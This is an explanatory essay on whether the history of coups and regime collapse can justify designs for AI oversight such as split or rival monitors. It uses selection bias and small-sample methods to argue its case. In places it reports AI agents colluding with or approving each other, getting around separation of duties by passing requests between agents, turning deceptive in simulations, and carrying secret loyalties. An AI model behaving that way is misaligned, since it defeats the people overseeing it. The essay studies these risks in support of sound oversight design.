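# How much can historical case comparisons justify claims about AI oversight design?

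## How an argument runs from the fall of regimes to the design of AI oversight

AI oversight is how people, or systems acting for them, watch, correct and stop AI systems. One kind of AI system is an agent, which acts by itself over many steps, for example by running programs or moving money. Oversight of an agent can include an engineer who reads its proposed change to a database before the change takes effect, a second AI model that reads its work and raises an alarm, and a switch that shuts both models down. Designers have to decide how many watchers there should be, which can overrule which, and what happens if a watcher fails or starts helping the AI it is meant to watch.

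Rulers have faced similar choices for a few thousand years. A regime is the set of people and rules that decides who governs a state and how. Every regime gives soldiers and officials the means to overthrow it, and must manage that risk. A regime collapses when it loses power against its will, and survives when it faces a comparable threat and keeps power. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of survival, because a regime that nobody ever tried to overthrow does not count, and its long life is weak evidence that its defences worked. The threat that comes up most in arguments about AI is the coup, in which soldiers or other insiders seize power by force or the threat of it.

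People look to the fall of regimes for lessons about AI oversight because developers can test oversight only on the systems they have, and the most worrying systems are more capable ones that nobody has built yet. The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that protections must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help someone seize a state. Oversight therefore has to be designed before most of the evidence exists, and the past is one of the few places to look in the meantime. Other histories are used too. For example, a 2025 expert report on AI policy for the state of California drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies. Regimes appeal because many rulers have lost control to their own powerful servants, which is the outcome people fear from AI.

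### The four steps

One might argue, for example, that AI oversight should be split among several monitors that check one another, because rulers who kept rival armed forces were harder to overthrow. Political scientists call the rulers' practice counterbalancing. A president keeps a palace guard or a militia alongside the regular army so that neither force can seize power alone. An argument from counterbalancing to AI oversight has to take four steps, whether or not its author states them all.

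1. Choose the cases. Someone picks rulers who faced coup attempts, some with rival forces and some without.
2. Find what separated collapse from survival. If the rulers with rival forces did better, there should be a mechanism, meaning a chain of steps by which the cause produces its effect. Here it might be that a plotting officer must either beat the other force or win it over, and that both are hard to do quickly and in secret.
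3. State where the finding holds. Perhaps it needs forces with separate commanders, or a capital small enough for the guard to reach the palace in time. Circumstances of this sort are scope conditions.
4. Carry the finding over to AI. Regimes are now the source of an analogy and AI systems its target. The people in charge of the AI take the ruler's place, the monitors take the place of the rival forces, and an AI system that escapes control takes the place of the coup.

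Most readers will rightly object to the fourth step, but the objection has to be more specific than "AI systems are not soldiers". A difference between source and target, or disanalogy, matters when the mechanism depends on the thing that differs. Monitors don't need food as soldiers do, but that difference is presumably harmless. A more serious difference is that two monitors may be copies of one model, while two forces are made up of different people. If the monitors are copies, winning over the second may take no extra work after the first, in which case the mechanism fails.

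People hold views close to the claim about split oversight, though careful advocates would not endorse so simple a version. A forum post, *preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, describes a future in which different organisations independently develop several AI systems of comparable ability. The systems audit one another, and significant actions need agreement among them. The post compares this arrangement to the constitutional separation of powers.

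Others argue for much the same design without appealing to history. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion gets harder as actors become more numerous and their knowledge and roles become more diverse and adversarial, and that designers can arrange these conditions more readily among AI systems than among people. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It's online material on the dangers of very capable AI, reaches the opposite conclusion, that AIs smart enough to matter would likely collude. It compares the arrangement to a city of feuding sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children, who can pay informers from a treasure chest only until the sociopaths are able to take it.

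The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI systems would do better by making deals with each other than by reporting each other to weaker humans, and neither side settles this by reasoning alone. Officers in rival forces have faced a similar choice, whether to fight a coup or join it, and there are records of what they did. If history can add anything to the case for split oversight, it is probably through these records.

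### Designs that borrow the separation of powers

Several designs for AI agents already copy political institutions. Chang (2025), in *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework*, draws on governmental systems and assigns a component to each branch. The language model is the executive and produces text. A component named DIKE is the legislature and sets ethical guardrails, and another, ERIS, is the judiciary, which interprets them in context and generates arguments against DIKE. Chang supports the design with adversarial testing and a demonstration that modelling emotions can steer the system's language towards ethical outcomes. This evidence is about the system itself and would be just as strong if no state had ever had three branches. Political history therefore supplies the design's layout and some names, but it is not evidence that the design works.

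The borrowing is more ambitious in Ruan (2026), *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. A "logic monopoly" is an agent's power to plan, carry out and evaluate its own actions. Ruan proposes to break it with three independent branches: one specifies the task and its limits, another performs the task within those limits, and a third verifies the output before anything irreversible happens. The paper reports that mixed attacks on agents in one benchmark succeeded 84.30% of the time on average across ten deployment scenarios, and that 31.4% of agents in a simulated economy turned deceptive during crises although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. These figures measure how badly agents behave without the branches, so they support doing something about the problem but would support a rival remedy equally well. The evidence for the remedy itself is a case study of a cross-border financial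 settlement, which works through the design only on paper.

The companion project, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), comes closest to a test. Ruan and Zhang imagine agents with different owners doing business on the open internet, where no single party can impose rules on all of them. The agents legislate by proposing and voting on rules, which become smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read. Ordinary deterministic software executes the work within those contracts. Humans adjudicate, since every agent can be traced to a responsible owner who bears the penalties. Agents cannot change the founding contracts or the rules by which others score them.

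The project draws on Douglass North's work on institutions, Bruce Ackerman's theory of the separation of powers and, above all, Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom's laboratory experiments provide baselines. People sharing a common pool reached 37% of the possible gain when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions. Ruan and Zhang also cite a replication with language-model agents by Dante (2025), in which the agents reached 100% with agreements plus sanctions but failed when they could only talk. A well-established finding about humans carried over in part, and nobody could have known which part without testing the agents.

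The planned experiment runs 200 agents for 200 rounds under four set-ups: no governance, rules in the agents' instructions only, enforced contracts, and the full system with incentives and simulated human judges. Halfway through, the experimenters add 15 hostile agents, five of whom vote as a bloc, and remove 20 of the most reputable agents. Ruan and Zhang fixed their predictions and failure criteria in advance. For example, they predict that the system will catch at least 80% of such blocs within two legislative rounds, and they count a rate under 50% as failure. They concede that this kind of bloc is the easiest to detect because its members cast identical ballots. As of the April 2026 version, only small pilots with mock contracts had finished, and the paper lists all its claims as hypotheses.

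That is an honest way to borrow from political thought, but it leaves the first three steps undone. AgentCity does not compare states that separated powers and lasted with states that separated them and fell. It takes the institution as given and builds it. The design also depends on conditions that a student of regimes would want to examine. It treats the four "clerk" agents that run registration, debate, inspection and drafting as trustworthy, and it assumes that most owners act in good faith. Ruan and Zhang say that no defence remains if the human judges are compromised and most agents turn hostile.

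A more modest comparison is with companies and banks. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the office rule that no one person should control a whole sensitive process. In its version, one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. The paper measures how much usefulness this loses and how much security it gains. It also notes that the office rule depends on people being unable to approve their own requests. Agents can get around this by passing requests through one another, so the separation no longer prevents self-approval. An argument from regimes should be as precise about why its mechanism works and what would break it.

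### When the coup is the event itself

All these designs use politics as an analogy, with AI systems standing in for officials or soldiers. Forethought is mostly concerned with a small group, or one person, using AI to seize power over a state. That would be a literal coup, so the history of coups bears on it directly, and there is no need to argue that AI systems resemble officials or soldiers. How well that history applies does depend on whether AI changes the conditions under which coups succeed.

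Forethought thinks AI could end rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation. Even dictators have needed that cooperation, and soldiers have stopped coups by refusing to join. AI systems that obey one person would remove this check, as would systems with secret loyalties, which somebody has built to serve a hidden master while appearing to serve the institution. The old finding that plotters need many people's cooperation applies only when they must rely on people who can refuse, and AI may end that condition. The argument uses the past as a baseline, but its forecast rests on claims about what will be different.

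An argument that uses historical cases directly doesn't have to infer from soldiers to software, but its earlier steps can still go wrong. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that very small forces have sometimes been enough if others stood aside. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forethought also cites Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba. The report dates this coup to 1963, but it happened in February 1964, and French troops put M'ba back in office within about two days. The case could be classed as a collapse if the study counts seizures of power, or as a survival if it counts changes of ruler, since M'ba lost power against his will but was governing a month later. It also looks like a poor example of how little force a coup needs, because the plotters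 had not neutralised the French troops who reversed it.

The report's recommendations come close to the claim about split oversight. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, so either different officers should command separate groups of systems or several officials should have to approve orders. Governments should also buy military AI from more than one provider. Forethought adds that this gives no protection if all the providers build with one project's AI, because that project could subvert them all. Where several projects are about equally capable, their systems could monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which would limit the harm from any one project's disloyal systems.

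The argument for that last proposal is different. Forethought defends it by reasoning about secret loyalties and does not cite rival armies as support. Anyone who cites palace guards to support it is arguing by analogy again, because the guards are now software. A single document can easily contain both uses of history, a page or two apart.

### How strong a claim a case can support

People also differ in how much they want a historical case to show, often without saying so. They can cite the same palace guard to support claims of five different strengths.

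| Strength of claim | What someone might say about split oversight | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Rival AI monitors are like rival guards | Nothing from history; an invented palace would do |
| Possibility | A guard can overthrow the ruler it protects, so a lone monitor might fail its overseers | One real case, correctly described |
| Hypothesis | Rival monitors may catch what a single monitor lets through | A mechanism that researchers can test on AI systems |
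| Estimate of likelihood | Splitting oversight makes loss of control less likely, by roughly so much | Collapses and survivals, with and without rival forces, and a reason to expect a similar effect in AI |
| Justification for a design | Developers should split oversight | The estimate, plus the costs and the alternatives |

The examples of the sociopaths and the children are illustrations, as is Ruan's settlement on paper. Showing that something is possible takes little evidence but is still useful. The case of the Mamluks, slave soldiers who killed their sultan in Egypt in 1250 and took the state, refutes the claim that a ruler's own guard cannot be the danger. AgentCity presents its argument as a hypothesis.

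The next step, to an estimate, is the big jump. Two hundred successful coups provide only the numerator of a success rate. Estimating how likely a coup is to succeed also requires data on the attempts that failed, and estimating whether rival forces help requires knowing which rulers had them. Political scientists have collected data of this kind, and there is some evidence that coup attempts fail more often against rulers who counterbalance. Such data could support an estimate about regimes, but an estimate about AI oversight also needs the fourth step.

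The claim about split oversight belongs in the bottom row of the table because it is about what developers should do. Extra monitors cost money and slow the work down, and they may learn to approve one another. A developer could put the same effort into improving one monitor or reducing the AI system's access. Even if rival armies had worked in every historical case, that would not show whether split oversight is better than these alternatives.

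## How the choice of cases biases the lesson

Lists of fallen regimes are easy to compile because historians write about events such as falls, but these lists alone can't show whether keeping rival armed forces protects a ruler. Suppose that 60 of 80 fallen rulers had no rival forces. If three quarters of all rulers also had none, then rulers with rival forces fell at the same rate as those without them.

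Choosing cases because of how they ended is selection on the outcome. Someone who studies only collapsed regimes can learn what share of them had some feature, but not how likely a regime with that feature is to collapse, because that also depends on how many regimes with the feature survived.

### Two hundred invented regimes

The difference between shares and risks is easiest to see in an invented population, where all the facts are known. Suppose 200 regimes all faced a comparable threat.

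| | Fell | Survived | Total | Risk of falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rival forces | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| Without rival forces | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% |

Regimes with rival forces were half as likely to fall as regimes without them. The rows can also be compared by the odds of falling, which are the number of regimes that fell divided by the number that survived. The odds are 20/60, or 1/3, with rival forces and 60/60, or 1, without them. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 1/3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups were equally likely to fall.

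A researcher who studies only the collapses finds that 20 out of 80, or 25%, had rival forces. This matches the true risk of collapse for regimes with rival forces only because there were also 80 such regimes. If there had been only 5 survivors with rival forces instead of 60, the risk would have been 20 out of 25, or 80%, but the researcher would still see the same 20 collapses with rival forces and 60 without. The collapses alone are therefore equally consistent with rival forces halving the risk and with rival forces greatly increasing it.

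The researcher can fix this without studying all 200 regimes. Suppose they draw 8 collapses and 8 survivals at random, and the draw happens to mirror the population exactly. Two of the collapses and four of the survivals then have rival forces. The odds of collapse are 2/4 with rival forces and 6/4 without, so the odds ratio is 1/3. This is correct because the researcher sampled one in ten collapses and one in fifteen survivals both with and without rival forces, so those fractions cancel in the division.

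The sample overstates the risk of collapse for both kinds of regime, because the researcher chose collapsed regimes for half the sample when only 40% of the population fell. In the sample, 2 of the 6 regimes with rival forces fell (33%), as did 6 of the 10 without them (60%). Estimating the true risks requires the 40% figure, which has to come from outside the sample.

Sixteen cases are also too few to provide evidence of the real effect of rival forces. If rival forces made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur with a probability of about 0.61 (the p-value from Fisher's exact test). With 40 collapses and 40 survivals in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.04.

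The researcher also has to draw cases fairly within each outcome, and historical arguments probably fail at this step most often. People remember betrayals by palace guards, so if the researcher picks 8 memorable collapses, 6 of them might involve rival forces. Compared with the same 8 survivals, these collapses give an odds ratio of 3, which makes rival forces look dangerous even though they work as a defence. Including survivals does not correct this bias, because the researcher picked the collapses for being memorable.

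### What Geddes found in wider samples

In the widely taught paper *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested influential arguments in comparative politics on countries that their proponents had left out.

Scholars who studied countries that industrialised fast, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments kept tight control over workers. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. To compare labour repression with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982, Geddes scored countries on a scale from 1, where unions organise freely and strikes are legal and reasonably common, to 4, where the state bans or runs the unions, strikes never happen, or violence against workers is severe.

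The five favourite cases showed no relationship between repression and growth, because all five were fairly repressive and all five grew. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth, which seemed to support the idea that repression helps growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1%.

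The East Asian result shows how researchers can select on the outcome by accident. Specialists on East Asia choose countries by region, but those countries were growing at 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region was nearly the same as choosing for fast growth. Geddes found that slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones, which nobody could have learned by studying only the fast-growing ones. Geddes does not claim that this refutes the theory, because a comparison of two variables leaves out everything else that affects growth.

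The year a study ends can also affect its conclusion. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in the early 1960s that inflation in Chile might fade once rival groups saw that they gained nothing by pushing up wages and prices. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. Studies of regimes face the same problem, since a ruler counted as a survivor in the final year of the data may fall the year after.

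### Does losing a war make revolution likelier?

The retest most relevant to regimes concerns *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and proposed a chain of causes. A foreign military threat pushes the state to reform. The dominant class resists, and if it has its own wealth and a share of power, its resistance splits the elite. If peasant villages are also close-knit and free of daily supervision by landlords, the peasants use the split to rebel, and the regime falls.

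Skocpol did include cases without revolution for parts of this chain. Prussia and Japan faced serious threats, but their dominant classes were too dependent on the state to block reform. In England in the 1640s and Germany in 1848, the elites split, but the villages could not take advantage of it. Skocpol never checked the foreign threat itself in this way. France was arguably the strongest power in the world in the 1780s, and many countries have come under as much pressure as it did then, but very few of them had revolutions.

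Geddes therefore looked at nine Latin American countries that seemed to have the kind of dominant class and village that Skocpol's theory requires. To avoid disputes over what counts as a threat, Geddes included only cases where a country lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory. A case fitted the theory if a revolution followed within 20 years. Of the eight defeats that qualified, only Bolivia's in 1935 fitted, with a revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes concluded that a broader choice of cases would have led Skocpol to a different answer.

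That conclusion depends on how one reads the theory. If it means that a foreign threat always brings revolution, or that revolution never happens without one, the Latin American cases refute it. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), points out that it might mean only that a threat makes revolution more likely, and that Geddes had collected the data to check this but did not do the calculation. After a defeat, revolution followed in 1 case out of 8. For countries without a recent defeat, Sekhon counted each 20-year stretch with neither a defeat nor a revolution as one observation. Their rate of revolution was about 1 in 18 using only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table, and about 1 in 34 using all nine. Sekhon calculates a probability of roughly 94% that revolution was more likely after defeat.

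So the data that seemed to refute the theory mildly support it. But this support is fragile because it depends on one case, Bolivia, where the revolution came 17 years after the defeat. Geddes chose the 20-year limit as a reasonable guess. With a 15-year limit, the rate after defeat would have been 0 in 8, and the comparison would have counted against the theory.

Sekhon agrees that Skocpol never supplied the figures that a claim about probabilities needs, and does not defend Skocpol's choice of cases. Sekhon also warns that even if revolutions are clearly more common after defeat, defeat may not be the cause. Weak states may attract invaders and also be prone to revolution, in which case defeat and revolution would go together even if neither caused the other. The comparison of invented regimes has the same problem. Perhaps only rich rulers can afford a second army, and their money keeps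 them in power.

### When the charge of bias fails

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, take selection bias seriously but think that critics see it where the problem is something else. They object to the Latin American test because Skocpol had ruled those countries out in advance. Skocpol's book limits its theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and it explicitly excludes the revolutions in Mexico and Bolivia. If causes work differently in former colonies, a different result there is what Skocpol would have predicted. Sekhon sides with Geddes here, because it is not clear why the causes should stop working outside those limits.

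A theorist can legitimately decide beforehand which cases a theory covers, as Skocpol did. But someone who defends a finding about regimes by saying that it holds only for a few old agrarian monarchies will find it hard to justify applying it to software.

Collier and Mahoney are also puzzled that Geddes found a stronger relationship in fast-growing East Asia than in the wider world, since keeping only cases with high outcomes should normally make a cause look weaker than it is. They illustrate the usual effect with a set of governments in which a single cause raises performance at a slope of 0.77. If the researcher keeps only the high performers, the slope falls to 0.18, because a government with little of the cause gets into the sample only if something else has raised its performance, which obscures the cause's effect. They suspect that Geddes's result arose because the causes of growth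 differed between regions, or because of how a few countries were classified. They think repression and growth would go together after all if three missing East Asian countries were returned to the sample of advanced economies and Chile, Argentina and Uruguay were reclassified.

They may well be right about the label, but it matters less for the practical lesson. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, anyone who had applied the East Asian pattern to the rest of the developing world on the basis of seven countries would have been guessing. Collier and Mahoney see a risk in the opposite direction for researchers who study a few extreme cases closely. Such researchers are good at finding unusual combinations of causes, and may then overrate them by assuming that they matter everywhere. Studying each case in more depth does not remove this risk, since the cases are still extreme.

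Collier and Mahoney point out that the comparison a study needs depends on its question. Their example is research on deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that a major book on the subject, by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, covered almost nothing but failures. George and Smoke answered that they wanted to explain why failures took different forms. Some attackers presented the defender with a finished conquest, while others began with a small probe or steady pressure. Researchers can explain those differences by studying only failures, but they can't learn how often deterrence fails that way. Collier and Mahoney note that George and Smoke sometimes wrote as if their cases did test the general theory.

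The same goes for palace guards. Someone can learn how guards betray rulers by studying only betrayals, and some of what they learn might help in designing monitors. But betrayals alone cannot show whether having a guard makes a ruler safer.

### Which revolutions scholars study

*The Comparative Method in Practice* (Beck 2017) looks beyond Skocpol's book to the whole field. It collects 148 comparative studies of revolution published between 1970 and 2009 and records which events each one used. The studies used 203 events, but 12 of these account for 39% of all the cases studied. Nicaragua's 1979 revolution is the most common, appearing in 26% of the studies, followed by the revolutions in Cuba, Russia and France.

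The list has no obvious principle behind it. Nicaragua appears in 39 studies, while Iran, which had its revolution in the same year, appears in 23. El Salvador and Guatemala are among the twelve although their insurgents never took power, so scholars did not choose only successful revolutions. Perhaps these places were in the news when the scholars were training, or many of the scholars read Spanish.

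Only 65 of the 148 studies explain how they chose their cases. Of those, nine mention the availability of data or the author's own interests, nine mention including cases where no revolution happened, and three describe some kind of sampling. In one of the three, as early as 1974, Diana Russell began with 160 possible rebellions, narrowed them to the 28 that met a definition, and drew at random from those. The share of studies that gave reasons for their choice fell from about half in the 1970s to less than 40% in the 2000s.

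If twenty scholarly books draw the same lesson about revolutions, but most of them discuss Nicaragua, Cuba and Russia, their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty independent findings would be. Beck similarly warns against treating repeated results as a confirmed theory.

### Precedents for AI danger

Writers on AI risk have a stronger reason than political scientists to collect disasters, because they are usually trying to persuade people that one could happen. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives historical examples of thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong. Miller chose them because each pattern had already done serious harm. The chapter closest to AI oversight is about hired soldiers who turned on their employers. It includes the Praetorian Guard, who murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned his throne, and the Janissaries, an Ottoman corps of slave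 soldiers who killed the reforming sultan Osman II. Miller concludes from examples like these that people are putting themselves into roles that have proved fatally exposed in the past.

The catalogue does not count the guards who stayed loyal. A commenter noted that most governments are not controlled by their national guard and asked for cases in which societies fought off such threats. The person who replied agreed that including successful defences would have made the article stronger.

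The list of warnings already includes a few cases in which the ruler or state survived. Wagner, the Russian mercenary company, marched on Moscow in 2023 but turned back within about a day, and Vladimir Putin stayed in power. Carthage nearly lost a war against its own unpaid mercenaries in the third century BC, but it won. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826. These cases are listed as warnings because they were frightening and damaging. That is a fair reason to include them in a catalogue of harm, but a poor one when the question is which rulers or states fell.

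Choosing Sudan as an example would affect the claim about split oversight. The government counterbalanced the regular army by building up the Rapid Support Forces, originally a collection of militias. In 2019 the two forces together removed the president, Omar al-Bashir, and in 2023 they went to war with each other. A reader who knew only this case would think counterbalancing a terrible idea, while one who knew only cases where a loyal second force rescued the ruler would draw the opposite conclusion, also from real cases.

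A parody on the forum LessWrong mocks this way of arguing. It copies the form of a serious report on why powerful AI will escape control by default, but argues instead that dictatorships cannot last, because the parts of a large country pursue their own goals, changing circumstances keep shifting power, and fear is too crude a tool to secure loyalty. It concludes that rebellion is inevitable and that we should expect to find almost no dictatorships or absolute monarchies in any period of history. Every step sounds reasonable, but the conclusion is plainly false. One commenter replied that of about 55 authoritarian leaders in power in 2015, 11 were 69 or older and on course to die of old age.

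Like Miller, the parody leaves out survivors, but it does so by listing only the reasons why a ruler might fall. The reply is also biased, because a count on any single day is more likely to include a long-lasting ruler than one who held power for a month, which makes dictators look safer than they are. The parody provides little evidence about AI, since an argument that is weak for dictators could still be sound for machines.

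Barnett (2024) argues in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that people pick analogies because they produce the desired impression, and that listeners then mistake the analogy for a model of how AI behaves. One example compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming now but tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. A critic replied that Barnett's own forecast, of AI systems that fit smoothly into human society, also rests on intuition rather than an explicit model. The criticism seems right, but it doesn't justify the chimpanzee analogy.

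One way to make the choice of cases less biased is to choose a group of past events, known as a reference class, before counting how many went badly. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes as a starting point for estimating the risk from AI. People can still disagree about which class is the right one, but the count at least includes the cases that went well.

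### What one case can do

Miller has a good answer to much of this. The essay responds to people who dismiss fears about superintelligence as fearmongering, and sets out to show that these fears extend patterns that already exist. A single case such as the Mamluks is enough to show that, however it was found. Barnett accepts this too, and does not object to using the chimpanzee to show that a badly behaved AI is logically possible.

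Sometimes knowing that something can happen is enough to justify a decision. If a developer learns that guards have joined the plotters they were meant to stop, the developer has a reason to test whether AI monitors would do the same. The test takes little effort compared with the possible loss, so it is justified even if the developer doesn't know how often guards did this.

An example from medicine shows both the value and the limits of one-sided cases. Sekhon describes Lawrence Craven, a general practitioner who noticed in 1948 that none of the 400 men to whom he had prescribed aspirin had suffered a heart attack. All 400 had taken the drug and had the same outcome, so Craven had nobody to compare them with. His observation was still valuable and turned out to be on the right track, but the American drug regulator did not approve aspirin for reducing the risk of heart attack until 1985,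 after a large randomised experiment.

### Which cases leave a record

Even a historian who wants a fair sample can draw only on surviving records. A plot that collapses because two officers lose their nerve may leave none, whereas a successful coup becomes widely known because it changes the government.

The invented regimes show how misleading this could be. Suppose chroniclers recorded all 80 collapses and all 60 survivals without rival forces, because those rulers had to fight in the streets to survive. Where there were rival forces, most plots failed quietly, and the chroniclers recorded only 20 of the 60 survivals. A historian who read every page would count 20 collapses and 20 survivals with rival forces, and 60 of each without. The odds ratio would be 1, and a defence that halved the risk would seem to have no effect.

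Errors can also run the other way. A government that wants an excuse to arrest its opponents may invent a plot, and a historian who believes it will count it as a plot the government survived. If governments of that sort also tend to keep several security services, rival services will look more protective than they are.

Some stories last because they illustrate a point well. Miller repeats one about Soviet factories that had to meet a quota measured in tons of nails and so made a few enormous, useless ones. One commenter, an economist, had heard the story many times, and another reader traced it to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Tales of treacherous guards may have been selected in a similar way, since a chronicler has little to write about a guard who served quietly for thirty years.

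Plots that never began are the hardest cases to recover. If officers decide that a rival force makes a coup hopeless, no threat occurs, and a study that compares only regimes under threat will leave the case out. Rival forces could do most of their good through this kind of deterrence. To find out, a researcher would have to start with all rulers, including those nobody tried to overthrow, and compare how often those with and without rival forces faced coup attempts.

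## What a handful of cases can and cannot show

Even fairly chosen cases may be too few to support a conclusion. Scholars who study regimes in depth often compare only a handful. Since the 1970s, many have justified this with two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843).

A researcher using the method of difference compares two cases that ended differently but are alike in every relevant way except one, and concludes that this one difference explains the outcomes. With the method of agreement, the researcher compares cases that ended the same way but have only one relevant feature in common, and concludes that this feature was the cause. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate agreement with four students who visit the school nurse. Coleslaw is the only food all four ate at lunch, so it is the suspected cause.

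The same reasoning works on regimes. Here are six invented ones, each of which faced a coup attempt.

| Regime | Rival forces | Regular pay for soldiers | Foreign ally | Growing economy | Agreed successor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Survived |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Survived |
| C | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Fell |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fell |
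| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Survived |
| F | No | No | No | No | Yes | Fell |

Regimes A and B both survived, and they match on only one of the five factors, rival forces. By the method of agreement, rival forces saved them. Regimes A and C match on everything except rival forces, and C fell, so the method of difference leads to the same conclusion. Across all the regimes, every one with rival forces survived and every one without them fell.

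### Four assumptions

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, argued that this reasoning needs four assumptions: causes are deterministic (they always produce their effect), measurements contain no errors, the outcome has a single cause, and causes do not interact. He thought that anyone who applies Mill's methods to a few cases has to accept these assumptions, even though they contradict any realistic view of most social processes. Small changes to the six regimes show how much the reasoning depends on each assumption.

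If outcomes are not deterministic, chance can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the plotters in regime C had taken a wrong turn on the way to the palace and the ruler had survived. The five factors would be the same as before, but A and C would now both have survived. A researcher who applied the method of agreement to this pair would rule out rival forces, which the original comparison identified as the only cause, because the two regimes differ on that factor. The researcher would then look for the cause among the four factors on which they match.

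Luck of this kind would be common. In the previous section's invented population of 200 regimes, 25% of regimes with rival forces fell, against 50% of those without. Suppose a researcher compares one regime of each kind, perfectly matched in every other way. Although the effect is large, the method of difference gives the right answer only if the regime with rival forces survives and the other falls, which has a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5). In half of comparisons, both regimes end the same way, and rival forces seem to make no difference. In the remaining 12.5%, only the regime with rival forces falls, so rival forces seem harmful.

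A measurement error can do as much damage. If a historian discovers that A's palace guard took orders from the army's commander, then A had no rival forces. A and C now match on all five factors, and nothing in the table can explain why they ended differently. Real regimes, such as M'ba's in Gabon, can be this hard to classify.

Now suppose D's foreign ally had sent troops and rescued the ruler. The four survivors, A, B, D and E, would then have no factor in common. By the method of agreement, neither rival forces nor the ally could be the cause of survival, although each had saved somebody.

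Interaction is harder to spot because it can leave the pattern intact. Perhaps soldiers who have neither regular pay nor an ally's troops to fear would join a plot whichever force they served in. The table fits that theory as well as it fits the theory that rival forces always work, because all three regimes with rival forces also had regular pay or a foreign ally.

### Too many factors for six regimes

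Five yes-or-no factors can occur in 2^5 = 32 combinations. Six regimes cover at most six of these, leaving at least 26 untested. A regime with any untested combination might survive or fall, so at least 2^26, or about 67 million, different rules for which regimes survive are consistent with all six cases.

Most of those rules are absurd, but a sensible researcher ignores them because of what they already believe about coups, not because of the six cases. Adding a sixth factor, such as the size of the capital, would double the number of combinations to 64.

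There are even fewer like-for-like comparisons. The other four factors make 16 possible settings, and rival forces might have a different effect in each, but the table has a matched pair, A and C, for only one. This limits arguments about AI oversight, which always concern a setting that no regime has been in.

### What five survivals are worth

Suppose a researcher finds five rulers with rival forces who faced serious coup attempts, and all five survived. The true rate of collapse could still be high, even though a clean record looks like stronger evidence than a mixed one.

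If each ruler had the same chance *p* of falling, and the five cases were independent, the chance that all five survived is (1 − *p*) to the power 5. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

So five survivals with no collapses are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collapse rate of up to 45%. In the invented population, rulers without rival forces fell 50% of the time, so this record would barely distinguish a good defence from no defence. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 29 survivals without a collapse, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. These figures assume that the researcher did not pick the five cases because they survived. If the researcher did, the record would be no evidence about the rate.

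Some methodologists are more hopeful about small numbers of cases. In 1998, the political scientist Douglas Dion found that five or six cases can be enough to establish with confidence that a condition is necessary for an outcome. The two results can be reconciled because the strength of evidence from cases without exceptions depends on the alternative they are tested against. Suppose five surviving regimes all had rival forces. If only half of all survivors had them, this would happen about 3% of the time, so the five cases are good evidence against that alternative. If 90% of survivors had them, it would happen 59% of the time. Five cases can therefore help to tell "always" from "half the time" but not from "nearly always", which is the distinction that people who design safeguards usually care about.

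### Defences of small comparisons

In *The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples*, Savolainen (1994) rejected all four of Lieberson's points. In Savolainen's view, Lieberson misunderstood how scholars use Mill's methods and what they want from explanations of particular cases, and had too narrow an idea of what a cause can be.

This is partly right. A scholar who wants to know why regime C fell is asking about a single past event, and may not need to know how often such regimes fall. A researcher can also allow for interaction by treating "rival forces plus regular pay" as a single factor. That fixes the logic, but the researcher then has to eliminate many more candidates using the same six regimes. Five yes-or-no factors give 40 combinations of two, counting the absence of a factor as well as its presence.

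In *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, Mahoney and Terrie (2007) write that statisticians usually estimate a cause's average effect across a large population, whereas comparative historians try to explain particular outcomes as completely as they can. The historians therefore have to correct every measurement error in every case, and missing an important cause counts heavily against their explanation. Adding even a modest number of cases is likely to bring in causes that the explanation leaves out, so these scholars keep their claims narrow. Mahoney and Terrie think that choosing cases by their outcome does little harm if the researcher covers the whole group the theory is about and doesn't generalise beyond it.

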